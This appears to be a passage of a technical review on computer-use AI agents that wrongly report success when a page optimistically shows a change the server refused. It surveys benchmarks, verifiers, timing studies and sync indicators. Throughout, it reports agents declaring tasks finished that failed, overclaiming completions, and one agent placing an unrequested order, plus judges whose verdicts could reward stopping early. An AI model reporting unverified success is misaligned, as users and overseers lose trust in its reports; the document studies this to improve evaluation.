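In a second round, the annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning and could revise their labels. They changed about 17% of their verdicts on whether the agent had achieved the goal, and 31 of the 34 changes went from success to failure. One annotator admitted giving too much credit to runs that looked mostly correct. The changes reflect well on the verifier, but they also show that people judging recordings lean towards success even when the screenshots contain evidence of failure, and they cannot detect a failure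 that the screenshots don't show.

The verifier follows a rule similar to the reflector's. The researchers write that "Screenshots serve as ground truth", and screenshots override whatever the agent claims. The rule is aimed at agents that make things up, such as one that reported a 6.2% improvement when the page showed 2.8%. A screenshot is the best evidence for that purpose, since the question is what the page contained.

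The Universal Verifier has an advantage over checkers that compare only two screenshots, because it can catch a rollback that the agent recorded without noticing. If the agent had kept working and later passed through the list of tickets, one of its screenshots might have shown ticket 4127 as "Open" again. The agent could easily overlook this while working on another task, but the verifier reviews the whole run and gives priority to the later of two equally relevant screenshots.

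Some test runs end before the risky step. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find a face wash and buy it on Amazon, but under the criteria the agent should stop just before the final purchase. This is a sensible precaution on a live shop, but such a run can't show whether the judge would recognize an order that failed to go through.

Developers use these judges' verdicts to train agents as well as to benchmark them, and Rosset and colleagues warn that wrong verdicts corrupt both. If a judge rewards runs that end on a green badge, whether or not the server kept the change, training would give an agent no reason to wait for the server and might teach it to stop as early as possible.

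An evaluation can avoid the shared error by looking up the stored record. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do this for some tasks in *LiveUIBench*, which tests small apps that an AI agent creates and runs for a user. They find the record by its permanent identifier and compare its saved values with the request, separately from what the app displays. They consider an on-screen acknowledgment proof only that the interface responded. The annotators of the Universal Verifier's runs had nothing comparable to look up.

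### When the agent looks

Everything so far would hold even for an agent that saw the screen continuously and thought instantly, but real agents see it only at long intervals. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the time between a screenshot and the action based on it. Over ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, it averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Newer models and faster hardware may well have shortened this delay, but a model that reasons about each step will always need some time.

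Suppose an agent with the average delay has more work to do on ticket 4127. It takes a screenshot half a second after clicking Submit, acts again at 7 seconds and takes another screenshot at 7.5 seconds, when the badge is still green. The badge doesn't show "Open" until the next screenshot, at 14.5 seconds. If the agent instead opens the next ticket at 7 seconds, it never sees the rollback.

Developers usually add a fixed pause after each action, but they don't agree on its length. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, found pauses from 0 to 10 seconds in the official agent scripts for OSWorld alone. After a short pause, the screenshot can show a half-drawn page, while a long pause wastes time, and brief messages may appear and disappear before it ends.

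Their alternative is NightWatch, a small model that monitors the screen continuously for the agent. It interrupts the agent's reasoning if a dialog or error appears, cancels a planned click if the target has disappeared, and wakes the agent once the screen has stopped changing. On 100 OSWorld tasks, NightWatch cut the time spent outside reasoning by a third, while the success rate stayed about the same (68.0% with it, 66.3% without).

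NightWatch could help with ticket 4127 if the page reported the refusal while the agent was still thinking. But on an optimistic page, it could wake the agent too soon. Because a page may pause while it loads, Su and colleagues trained the model on what recorded screens did next. This works if an unfinished page looks different from a finished one. The green badge appears at once and then doesn't change for ten seconds, so NightWatch would probably wake the agent almost immediately. An agent that had slept for a little over ten seconds would have seen the refusal.

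### Four ways to be out of step

Chen and Wang (2026) describe such timing problems more precisely in *One Step, Four Clocks*. They divide each step into four events: something changes in the application, the agent receives an observation, the agent commits to an action it can no longer revise, and the application receives that action. A step can fail in four ways, depending on the order of these events. The last column of the table applies these four kinds of failure to ticket 4127, assuming a help desk that reports refusals.

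| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The evidence disappears before the agent observes it | An error message appears and fades between two screenshots |
| Stale | The agent acts on an old observation although a newer one is available | The latest screenshot shows "Open", but the agent reports success on the basis of an earlier one |
| Invalidated | The action is right when the agent commits to it and wrong when it arrives | An error banner pushes a button down just before the agent's click lands |
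| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has passed | The agent clicks "Retry" in an error message that has already gone |

The original mistake on ticket 4127 doesn't appear in the table. The screenshot at half a second was up to date, no evidence had disappeared yet, and nothing on the server had changed. Chen and Wang's scheme covers screens that change while the agent is thinking, and they recommend fresher observations and faster responses. On an optimistic page, the freshest observation may be the wrong one to trust, and responding faster makes the agent check the screen even sooner.

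Their framework is more useful once the refusal arrives. To study the four failures, Chen and Wang built a set of tasks called ChronotopeGym and ran them under three conditions. In Paused, the task stops while the agent thinks, while in Live it continues. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots as in Live, but its response stays valid however long it takes. Comparing Replay with Live shows whether an agent is confused by the changing screen or chooses correctly but responds too late.

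In the Disappearing Notification task, the agent has to click a temporary button before it vanishes. An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial and failed in every Live one. It always identified the right button, but it took 5.3 seconds to respond and the notification lasted only 4.

Another agent, which plans a step and then locates the target separately, also fell from 96% success in Replay to 29% in Live. With a 27-billion-parameter model, Agent S3, an existing system for controlling a computer, succeeded in 88% of Live trials when it had 16 seconds to respond and in none when it had 8. Chen and Wang's own controller, which needs far fewer model calls, reached 100% at 8 seconds with the same model. All of these tests ran on a single Nvidia GB10 chip, so the exact thresholds would shift on other hardware.

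Clicking a notice in time is harder than reading one. To learn that a change failed, an agent needs only one screenshot taken while the error message is visible, and it can take as long as it needs to interpret that screenshot. The Qwen agent that failed every Live trial might have easily read a 4-second error message if a screenshot had captured it. However, the agents in ChronotopeGym had instructions to respond to a notification, while an agent resolving tickets isn't expecting one.

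An agent could do well in a test that pauses between steps and still miss most of the error messages on a live page. A help desk that froze in this way, for example, would keep every message on the screen until the agent had read it.

### Error messages between screenshots

*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a web task in which a prompt briefly appeared with a cache error and an instruction to click Refresh. An ordinary agent relied on its current screenshot, taken after the prompt had disappeared, so it misjudged the state of the page and kept clicking the login button. A system that tracked what had appeared between steps recovered the prompt, clicked Refresh and finished the task.

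The chance of missing a message is easy to estimate if the agent takes screenshots at regular intervals. Say that an error message stays up for 5 seconds and the agent takes a screenshot every 8 seconds, which allows for the average delay that Xu measured plus a short pause after the action. The message can begin at any point in the 8-second cycle with equal probability. The agent misses it if it begins within the first 3 seconds after a screenshot, because it then ends before the next one:

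```
P(missed) = (8 − 5) / 8 = 0.375
```

So the agent misses 37.5% of such messages. In general, the chance of missing a message that lasts *d* seconds, with screenshots *T* seconds apart, is 1 − *d*/*T*, or zero if the message lasts at least as long as the interval. With the longest delay in Xu's measurements, 13.23 seconds, the agent would miss about 62% even without a pause.

Irregular intervals make this worse. If the intervals alternate between 4 and 12 seconds, the average is still 8, but the agent now misses about 44% of the messages. It catches every message that begins during a short interval but misses more than half of those that begin during a long one, and the long intervals take up three quarters of the time. Real agents also have irregular intervals, because they think longer about some steps than others.

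Even if a screenshot captures the error message, the agent may not be able to tell which change failed. It may be working on another ticket by the time the message appears, and a message such as "Could not save changes" doesn't identify the ticket it refers to. The agent might reasonably conclude that its latest change had failed and repeat it, even though it had succeeded.

An agent that has already stopped always misses the message that a change was refused, so the last change in a task is the riskiest. Suppose an agent makes five changes, each equally likely to fail, and stops right after the fifth. If any refusals of the first four arrive while it is still working on a page that shows them, it misses 37.5% of those messages. It also misses every message about the fifth, which brings the total to half of all refusal messages.

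The only change in ticket 4127 was also the last, so the agent would have missed any error message about it.

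## How agents behave when the page wrongly shows success

The agent on ticket 4127 could have discovered the refusal by waiting ten seconds or reopening the ticket later. Experiments suggest that agents often skip such checks. In the most relevant experiment, websites returned a success response without saving the change, and six agents failed 70% of the runs.

No published benchmark seems to test a delayed rollback, so the evidence comes from related situations, such as forged success responses and clicks that do nothing. Both can lead to a **false success**, where the agent declares a run finished although a required change is missing.

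### A website that forges success

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents BreakingWeb, a benchmark of 519 tasks on seven imitation websites, including copies of Gmail, Amazon and the trading app Robinhood. Each agent attempts every task twice, with no memory of the other attempt: once on the ordinary site and once with an added complication, such as a slow response, a near-identical decoy product or a temporary error. The instruction and the conditions for success stay the same, so the difference between the two pass rates shows the effect of the complication.

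A program scores each run by comparing the site's stored data before and after. If the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, an agent fails if it marks only four, or all five plus an unrelated message. The agent's own report doesn't affect the score.

One type of complication, which Yin and colleagues call "fabricated success", works like this when an agent clicks "Add to cart":

1. The page sends the usual request.
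2. Software in front of the shop's server intercepts the request and never passes it on.
3. The software sends back a success response with the details of an invented cart item. In some versions it adds the text "Saved.", which the page displays in a green banner.
4. The cart on the server stays empty.

The site works normally again after a set number of forged responses, so an agent can recover if it opens the cart, sees that the item is missing and adds it again. This requires a **re-read**, a new observation meant to get the value from the server rather than from the front end's memory. Yin and colleagues included only complications that a competent user could notice and work around.

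### How often the agents failed

The six main agents read each page as text, using its accessibility tree. They ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of their 3,114 runs with a complication, 504 involved fabricated success, and 354 of those failed. Failure rates ranged from 62% for the best model to 94% for GPT-5.4 mini.

The forged response didn't cause all of these failures. The same agents failed about 44% of all tasks even on the unmodified sites, because many of the tasks are long or tricky. The drop in pass rate on the same tasks is a better measure of the forged response's effect. Yin and colleagues found a drop of 51.5 percentage points on tasks where a silent failure was the only complication, compared with 4.8 points where the only complication was decoys. They didn't assign the complications at random, so the two groups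 of tasks may differ in other ways, but the gap is very large.

Yin and colleagues also grouped the complications by the main skill an agent needs to overcome them. The table shows pass rates for the verification group, where the agent has to check that its action had the intended result. Fabricated success is the main example, but the group also includes other traps, such as planted wrong answers.

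| Who did the tasks | What they saw | Unmodified site | With a complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Page text | 80.3% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Page text | 73.2% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Page text | 71.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Page text | 47.9% | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Page text | 71.8% | 39.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Page text | 63.4% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Screenshots | 43.7% | 15.5% |
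| GPT-5.4 | Screenshots | 19.7% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Screenshots | 49.3% | 15.5% |
| People, first attempt | The website | 95% | 85% |
| People, second attempt | The website | 95% | 85% |

The agents that read text lost 40% to 59% of their original pass rate. Those that worked from screenshots started with a much lower pass rate and lost 65% to 72% of it. People lost about 10% of theirs.

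The people had some advantages, since they were research collaborators of the team and, on their second attempt, had just done the same task. They also did only a subset of 140 tasks, with 7 to 45 in each skill group. But the second attempt didn't improve their result in the verification group. Across all types of complication, people's pass rate fell by 10 points on the first attempt, compared with an average of 22.9 points for the six text-reading agents.

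The agents' prompt included an instruction to verify that the task was complete before reporting back. Anthropic suggests a similar prompt to developers. The weakness of both prompts is that neither specifies what counts as evidence, and a "Saved" banner looks like evidence.

A single check may not be enough either. In a smaller test with three text-reading agents, the researchers varied the number of forged responses from zero to three, and each additional one lowered all three agents' pass rates. If an agent finds the cart empty, adds the item again and trusts a second forged success message, it still ends up with an empty cart, so to be safe it has to check again after every retry.

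### What the agent's "done" is worth

Four of the six text-reading agents declared the task finished in at least 99% of their runs with a complication. Their reports, like the green badge on ticket 4127, therefore give almost no information about whether the task succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, failed 55.5% of these runs, and 54% of the runs it declared finished had failed.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs finished. Of those runs, 55% of Opus's and 58% of Sonnet's had failed. The researchers conclude that these two agents were no more accurate than the others when they declared a task finished. This is true, but their reports were slightly more informative to a user who knew their overall failure rates. Opus failed 68% of all its runs with a complication, so a user who saw it report "done" could lower their estimate of the chance of failure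 by about 13 points.

Giving the agents more time probably wouldn't help much. Fewer than 1% of the runs hit the limit of 40 actions, and most of the text-reading agents ended their runs themselves. Yin and colleagues recommend that an agent re-read the relevant data before it declares a task finished. This seems like good advice, but they didn't test an agent that follows it, so their work doesn't show how many failures it would prevent.

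### A share sale that never happened

The shortest published example involves a return on the imitation Amazon site. An agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted the return, received a forged success response and declared the task finished at step 5. It never checked the order's status. The same agent completed the task on the unmodified site.

A longer example shows that an agent can handle one kind of failure well and then miss another. The task, on the imitation Robinhood site, was to sell all shares of the worst-performing investment at the market price, then use the proceeds to buy as many whole shares as possible of the best-performing one. The agent, again using Gemini 3.1 Pro, took 22 steps:

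- **Step 4:** The site answered an order with a server error, which the researchers had injected.
- **Step 5:** The agent noticed the error and switched to the site's advanced trading page.
- **Step 9:** It tried a limit order, which goes through only at a chosen price or better.
- **Step 11:** The site began to return forged success responses, with the order's status given as "pending".
- **Step 22:** The agent reported that it had sold all 92 shares of one fund and submitted an order for 79 shares of McDonald's (ticker MCD), and that "Both orders were successfully placed."

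The server had recorded no completed sale or purchase, and the run failed all eight checks. The scoring program also found an order that the task hadn't called for, so the failed attempt may have done some harm.

The agent reacted sensibly to the visible error at step 4 by finding another route without help. But it then took a message about a pending order as proof of a sale, although the word "pending" was on the page. Its second order depended on money from the first. An agent that accepts a false success in the middle of a task can base later steps on something that never happened.

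This example is closer to an optimistic page than most of BreakingWeb is, because the site labeled the order as unfinished. The agent did not check again despite the label.

### What the 75% figure measures

Yin and colleagues call a false success a "belief failure". They found that 75% of the text-reading agents' failures were of this kind. This figure covers all types of complication, not only cases in which a page misled the agent about a saved change.

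They sorted the failed runs automatically. Simplified, the rules were:

```
if the agent declared the run finished
   and a required change is missing:
       belief failure
else if the agent repeated one action at least 5 times in a row:
       action failure
else if the agent declared the run finished
   and changed data it should have left alone:
       overreach
```

The first rule applies regardless of why the change is missing. In one example, the task was to order the best-value item among five-star kitchen products, and the researchers had planted several near-identical decoys. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the products by rating, ordered the first one on the list, which was the wrong product, and confidently named it in its final report. This is a belief failure, even though the page never showed a false confirmation.

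Belief failures made up 81% of failures in the group of tasks that depended on finding the right item, and 73% in the verification group. So the 75% is mostly evidence that these agents tend to stop while they are wrong, whatever caused the error.

The figure also leaves out runs that fit none of the rules, mainly those that ended without any declaration. If those runs counted as failures of another kind, the share of belief failures among the text-reading agents would be 66%, still a clear majority.

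Among the three agents that worked from screenshots, only 42% of failures were belief failures, while 57% were action failures, mostly endless repetition of one action. These agents often couldn't operate the page at all. GPT-5.4 was the exception. When it worked from screenshots, two thirds of its failures were belief failures, and 94% of the runs it declared finished had failed.

### How a late rollback would differ

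A forged response simulates a server that reports success but stores nothing, so no refusal arrives to correct the screen. On ticket 4127, a refusal did arrive and corrected it.

This makes BreakingWeb harder than ticket 4127 in one way, because waiting doesn't help. An agent would learn nothing by watching the "Saved" banner, but it would see the rollback if it waited ten seconds on the ticket page. BreakingWeb is easier in that the agent can re-read at once and get a clear answer. An empty cart means that the item wasn't added and no request is still pending. If an agent re-read ticket 4127 after two seconds and found "Open", it couldn't tell whether the server had rejected the change or hadn't processed it yet.

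An agent that stops at the first success message would fail in both cases. Since so many of the runs in BreakingWeb ended that way, the same agents probably wouldn't catch late rollbacks reliably. This is a guess, and the size of the effect could be quite different.

BreakingWeb's catalog has three entries in a category called "optimistic conflict", in which the server refuses an edit because someone else has changed the same record. Despite its name, the category doesn't test optimistic updates.

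The paper's best results come from agents that read text, while many computer-use agents rely on screenshots. The difference may be small for this failure, since the text and the screenshot come from the same front end, but the screenshot agents did so badly on the unmodified sites that the two are hard to compare. All the models tested are also older than the current ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which may check their work more carefully.

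### Clicks that visibly do nothing

Agents cope much better when they can see on the page that an action failed. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten artificial websites. In one setting, each click or text entry had a 35% chance of doing nothing. For example, an agent would click Submit and the form would still be there.

On average, the agents passed 53.9% of the checkpoints in these tasks on the normal sites and 46.1% when actions failed at random, a drop of 7.8 points, or about a seventh.

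It's a surprisingly small drop for such an unreliable website. People needed seven steps for a typical task. If an agent also needed seven, and never repeated an action that had failed, its chance of getting through would be:

```
0.65^7 ≈ 0.05
```

So the agents must have noticed many of the failures and tried again. People passed every checkpoint in both settings, and their average number of steps rose from 7.0 to 10.3. They seem to have repeated each failed action until it worked, which would take 7 / 0.65, or about 10.8 steps.

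On BreakingWeb's partial-credit score, which allows a fairer comparison with StressWeb, the text-reading agents lost between 22 and 30 points in the verification group. That is roughly three to four times as much as the agents in StressWeb lost to failed clicks. The exact ratio means little because the two benchmarks use different models, websites and scoring rules. The agents in StressWeb also received a record of their earlier actions and the outcomes, which may have helped them notice failures. Still, one would expect a difference in this direction, since an agent has more reason to try again when the page is unchanged than when it shows a success message.

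Optimistic pages turn the easier case into the harder one because they initially show a refused change as a success.

Agents also make false claims when the page isn't misleading. On StressWeb's normal sites, they claimed more successes than they had achieved. The gap was widest on sites changed so that some buttons needed a double click. In the worst case, agents claimed 5.3 times as many successful tasks as they had completed.

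### False success on ordinary websites

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) also shows how often agents declare success when nobody is trying to mislead them. The researchers tested agents on 152 tasks on six Russian-language imitation sites, including a bookstore, a hotel search and a train-ticket service. The sites log events such as choosing a date or adding an item to the cart, and a task counts as successful if the log contains all the required events. The researchers separately recorded whether the agent declared the task finished.

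The table shows six of the 24 combinations of model and harness tested. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of tasks declared finished that had actually failed.

| Model and harness | Declared finished | Confirmed by the log | Failed, of those declared finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenManus | 100% | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenHands | 64% | 63% | 5% |
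| Gemini 3.8 Flash with OpenManus | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with OpenHands | 46% | 57% | 1% |
| OpenCUA-72B, from screenshots | 72% | 42% | 42% |
| Fara-1.5-9B, from screenshots | 57% | 64% | 14% |

With OpenManus, GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to have finished every task but had completed only 59% of them, so 41% of its claims were wrong. With OpenHands, the same model completed slightly more tasks, and only 5% of its claims were wrong. The reliability of a model's completion claims therefore depends heavily on the harness, and an error rate reported without naming the harness means little.

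It's less clear why OpenHands did so well. Its agents also left many successful tasks unreported, so greater honesty about failure doesn't fully explain the result. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 87 tasks with OpenHands, and 18 of those runs ended without a declaration. A run that ends in a software error counts as undeclared, so some of the apparent caution may have come from crashes. Each combination also ran only once.

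These models are newer than the ones in BreakingWeb, and some of them still claimed far too much. But WebPageBench can't show how they would respond to a change that a server refuses. Its pages write the events in the log, and the browser stores the contents of the cart, so there is no separate server record that could contradict the page. The false claims in the table come from ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong tariff or leaving out a step.

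*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) describes ParaGUI, a system in which a planner divides a task among agents that work in parallel. According to the paper, ParaGUI failed 125 tasks and reported success in 111 of them, or 89%. In the other 14, it either gave up openly or ran out of its budget. Because the count leaves out the tasks that ParaGUI completed, it doesn't show what share of its success reports were false.

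False success also occurs in desktop programs, without a web server. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents that use an application's windows and menus with agents that use text commands, on 440 desktop tasks. They examined 80 failed runs by GPT-5.4, the best screen-based agent, and found a "self-checking and verification gap", in which agents took a plausible series of steps and declared success without checking that the result existed.

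In one run, the agent had to add three labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity and export them to a text file. It did the difficult part, creating all three labels at the right times, then used an export dialog and stopped, but the text file didn't exist. The agent could have discovered this in a few seconds by looking in the folder.

Zhou and colleagues don't give a separate figure for how often this happened. They assigned each failed run one main cause and counted runs like this one under problems with navigation or the sequence of steps.

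### Success reported too early by the agent's own software

A mistake in the harness can also cause a false success, even if the page is correct.

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, studied 335 failures in 40 open-source agent applications. In 119 of them, the software did the wrong thing without any error or other signal that would have stopped it. One agent, gemini-browser, reported saving a file it had never written. Another, UI-TARS-desktop, typed a WhatsApp message and clicked where it saw the Send button, but its own transparent status window covered the button and took the click, so the message was never sent.

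In eight of the applications, the harness reported on an action too early. For example, a program called cua reported that a key press had succeeded before the operating system had finished redrawing the screen, so the next screenshot showed the old state. This is a bit like an optimistic update in reverse, because the model receives a report of success but a screenshot that shows no change. It might then press the key again.

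Such early reports account for only about 11 of the 335 failures. These counts don't show how often each problem occurs in practice, because the researchers started with 99 confirmed defects, mostly from users' bug reports, and then searched the other applications for the same mistakes.

Many of these defects are visible in the code, so Shao and colleagues wrote a program called MalvaGuard to find them before anyone runs the agent. It looks for places where the code acts on an interface or accepts the result of an action, and issues a warning if it finds no suitable check nearby.

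In a test on 20 further applications with 112 known defects, MalvaGuard reported 150 defects, of which 86 were real. It found 76.8% of the known defects, and 57.3% of its reports were correct. That seems useful for a quick review if a developer has time to dismiss the false alarms.

In one of its correct reports, MalvaGuard flagged a function in Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers. The function performed an action on a page and immediately returned "completed" without looking at the page again. MalvaGuard also flagged a 0.3-second pause elsewhere in Skyvern's code, but this was a false alarm because the code had another way to recover if the action failed.

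MalvaGuard suggested fixing the function that returned "completed" too early by checking the visible state of the interface after the action. This check would catch a click that had no effect, but not the refusal on ticket 4127.

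## Signs on the screen that a change is pending or saved

On ticket 4127, the green badge was the agent's only evidence. Besides the changed value, many applications show a **sync indicator**, an on-screen sign of whether changes have reached the server, such as a "Saving" label, an order number, or a clock next to a message. A good indicator can stop an agent from reporting success too early.

How reliable a sign is depends on what the front end needs in order to show it. The front end can turn a badge green after a click alone. It has to track unfinished requests to show a "Saving" label, and it normally needs a response from the server to show an order number.

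| Sign | What triggers it | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited value, such as a green badge | The click | The front end registered the edit | The server may still refuse the change |
| Success message, such as "Saved" | The click or the server's response, depending on the code | Little, unless the agent knows which of the two triggered it | Both versions look the same |
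| "Saving", a faded item or a clock | An unfinished request or a queued change | The front end has no answer yet | It can stay after the server has acted, if the response gets lost |
| Message in an outbox | A message waiting on the device | The message hasn't gone out | It may go out after the agent has reported a failure |
| "Saving" label that disappears | The front end stops tracking the change | The attempt has ended | Some front ends also remove the label after a failure |
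| Order number or time of saving | Normally the server's response | The server processed the request | The front end can make up a temporary number or use the device's clock |
| Error message | A refusal, a timeout or a lost connection | Something went wrong | The server may have made the change anyway |

### Signs that need only a click

AgentUI is a React library for pages connected to an AI agent. In an example from its *Optimistic updates*, a user clicks a button to confirm a quote. The code immediately changes the displayed status to "confirmed", and a comment after that step marks where the developer should "fire your real action". So the page shows "confirmed" before it sends any request to the server. An agent could easily mistake this word, which is only the name of the quote's new status, for the server's confirmation.

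Reading the page's structure wouldn't help, because the example also copies the provisional status into the *data-status* attribute. The code gives the provisional status a lifetime of five seconds, but the library doesn't start a timer. If the developer doesn't add one and the server's answer never arrives, the quote could stay "confirmed" for as long as the page is open.

A success message may not mean that a change was saved. One developer may show "Saved" immediately after a click and another only after the server responds, and an agent can't see the difference. Even a message shown after the server responds can be wrong, like the forged "Saved." banners in BreakingWeb.

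### Signs that a change is pending

A pending sign is more useful, because a front end rarely shows one without a reason. In one of React's examples, a new to-do item appears at once, followed by the text "(Adding...)", which disappears when the saved item replaces the provisional one. An agent that sees such a label shouldn't report success yet.

TanStack's example shows a pending item at half opacity instead. People easily notice a faded row in a list, but a model might miss it in a screenshot. The accessibility tree normally contains the item's text but not its opacity, so an agent that reads the page as text would probably see an ordinary item. React's label avoids this problem because it is text.

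A page can mark one item as pending but leave related parts unmarked. React's shopping cart example puts three dots after an item whose quantity is changing, but the total at the bottom already includes the new quantity and has no dots. An agent asked to report the total could pass on a provisional number without warning. When the user removes an item, it vanishes from the cart immediately, so there is nowhere to put the dots.

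Trello, an app for organizing tasks as cards on a board, shows a loading symbol while a change is pending. According to *Sync indicators*, by Trello's owner, Atlassian, the symbol stands still while the change is queued, rotates while it is syncing, and disappears afterwards. A person can tell at a glance whether a change is queued or syncing, but a single screenshot can't show the difference because it doesn't capture movement.

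### Why a missing sign proves little

In Trello's design, no symbol means that the server has the change. But a symbol can also be missing because Atlassian's developers, who didn't want to clutter the app, show it only for boards, cards, comments and attachments. They also worried that having no symbols at all would give users "false confidence".

The symbol may also be missing because the app has stopped trying to save the change. Atlassian's *Sync failure handling* explains that if a change fails permanently, for example because someone else has deleted the card, the app drops the change and moves on. At first, the developers relied on a later read from the server to overwrite the failed edit on the device. They call this lazy but say it works fairly well, which seems right for people who keep using the app. Until that read, though, the card would presumably show the failed edit with no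 loading symbol, like a saved one.

Two Atlassian bug reports describe worse cases in Trello's iOS app. In *Offline changes lost after syncing Trello iOS app*, changes that users made offline leave the app's list of pending changes as if they had synced, but never reach the server. In *Trello iOS sync queue unresponsive*, changes stay stuck in that list and the app shows no error. An agent that checked the list would see that the stuck changes were still pending, but would wrongly conclude that the lost ones had been saved. Atlassian hadn't worked out how to reproduce either bug, so it's hard to say how common they are.

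What an agent learns when a "Saving" label disappears depends on how the front end handles refusals. Suppose again that the server refuses 2% of changes. After a share *r* of those refusals, the front end removes the label but leaves the edited value on screen. If the label has gone and the badge still reads "Resolved", the chance that the server refused the change is:

```
P(refused | label gone, still "Resolved") = 0.02r / (0.02r + 0.98)
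```

If the front end always restores the old value when it removes the label, *r* and the risk are both 0. If it fails to restore the value in one refusal out of ten, the risk is about 0.2%. If it never restores the value, the risk is still 2%, and the agent has learned nothing about refusals. An agent usually doesn't know *r*, and the formula doesn't account for servers that report success without storing the change.

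Sometimes a sign is missing because the program that draws it isn't running. Microsoft's *What do the OneDrive icons mean?* gives this as one explanation for a missing icon in OneDrive, the company's file-syncing service. The program may also be hidden or not installed.

### What "saved" and "sent" mean in real products

"Saved" can mean saved on the user's device. Google's *New document save status and offline indicator for Docs, Sheets, and Slides* (2020) explains that in Google Docs, the text next to a document's name shows whether the document is saved to the cloud or to the device. Android Police's *Google Docs, Sheets, and Slides apps pick up new search bar* (2020) describes the icons: a cloud with a check mark for work saved online, a computer with a check mark for work saved locally, and two arrows in a circle for work still being saved.

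When the computer is offline, Google Docs shows "Working offline" but still displays the saving text and animation. An agent that saw "Saving…" appear and disappear might conclude that the edit had reached Google's servers, when it was saved only on that computer.

The news site 9to5Google reported that the default icon is a cloud with a check mark, which changes to "Saving…" as the user types. The cloud then returns with the words "Saved to Drive", which disappear after a few seconds. Even online, a screenshot taken just before "Saving…" appears could show the check mark from the previous save, so seeing "Saving…" and then the cloud is better evidence that a change was saved than seeing the cloud alone. If the icon is too small to read, the agent can click it for details.

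Gmail makes offline messages easier to spot. According to Google's *Set up & use Gmail offline*, it puts them in an "Outbox" folder and sends them when the computer reconnects, but only if Chrome is open. If the harness closes the browser when the agent finishes, the message could wait until someone next opens Chrome. If the harness also deletes the browser's virtual machine, the message would probably be lost.

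Messaging apps have some of the most detailed signs. WhatsApp's *How to check read receipts* lists four:

- **Clock:** the message is not yet sent or delivered.
- **One check mark:** the message is sent, which means that it has reached WhatsApp's servers, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp finally tells you when your messages have been read* (2014).
- **Two check marks:** the message has reached the recipient's phone or a linked device.
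- **Two blue check marks:** the recipient has read it.

One check mark is enough if the task is to send a message, but an agent that has to make sure a customer receives it should wait for the second. In a group chat, the second appears only when everyone has received the message. Missing blue marks don't show that the message is unread, because the recipient may have turned off read receipts.

The same symbol can mean different things in different apps. According to Telegram's design guide, *Sending Messages*, two check marks mean that the recipient has read the message. An agent that applied Telegram's rule to WhatsApp could wrongly report that a customer had read a message. The Next Web noted that many people made this mistake with WhatsApp before the blue marks existed.

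OneDrive's check marks mainly show that a file is on the device, not that a change has been sent. According to the current version of Microsoft's page, a green circle with a white check mark means that the user has chosen to keep the file on the device at all times. A white circle with a green check mark means that OneDrive has downloaded the file and the user can open it offline. Circular arrows mean that syncing is in progress, and a red circle with a white cross means that it has failed.

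| Product | Sign | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs | Cloud with a check mark | Saved online |
| Google Docs | Computer with a check mark | Saved on this device |
| WhatsApp | One check mark | Reached WhatsApp's servers |
| WhatsApp | Two check marks | Reached the recipient's device |
| Telegram | Two check marks | The recipient has read the message |
| OneDrive | Check mark in a green or white circle | Available on this device |

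Failure notices also differ in how specific they are. Slack, a workplace chat app, uses the notice "Slack couldn't send this message" for a particular message, which is more helpful than a general "Could not save changes". Slack's *Some users are unable to post messages* (2022) describes an incident in which a faulty code change caused this notice to appear for nearly four hours. Slack undid the change and then asked affected users to reload the app, probably because open windows were still running the faulty code. An agent that kept retrying in the same window might have failed even after the repair.

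Telegram also shows a failed send next to the message. According to its guide, an exclamation mark appears there if the app can't connect for five minutes, and tapping the message brings up options to resend or delete it. This works well for an agent that returns to the chat later, but one that stops checking after a minute would see only the clock icon for a pending message.

### One indicator for many changes

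Some applications have a single indicator for the whole page or account, which may not cover the change an agent is checking. OneDrive, for example, has one icon for the account and separate icons for files. The arrows on the account icon appear during both uploads and downloads, so they don't show which file is moving or in which direction.

A page-wide message can also be out of date. Deno's *waitForPendingWrites*, a copy of the documentation for a Firestore function, describes how to wait until the server has acknowledged all of a user's pending writes. A help desk could use this function to show "All changes saved" at the top of the page. But the function ignores writes the user makes after the page calls it. If the page called it just before the agent resolved ticket 4127, the message could appear while that change was still pending.

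A pending sign can also stay on screen after the agent's own change has been saved. In Trello, a card shows the loading symbol while anything on it is still syncing, such as a large attachment. An agent that had only edited the card's description might wait for minutes after the server had saved the edit.

### Numbers and times that come from the server

An order number is usually better evidence that a purchase was saved than any label, because the shop's server normally assigns it. If a page shows "Order 58213" after an agent clicks "Buy", the front end could not easily have generated the right number itself, because it has no count of other customers' recent orders.

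Any device can create a long random identifier that is almost certain to be unique. AgentUI's example creates one before it contacts the server, and takes the time from the device's clock. Firestore also gives a new document an identifier automatically, according to the comments on esm.sh, and doesn't need the server's answer to do so.

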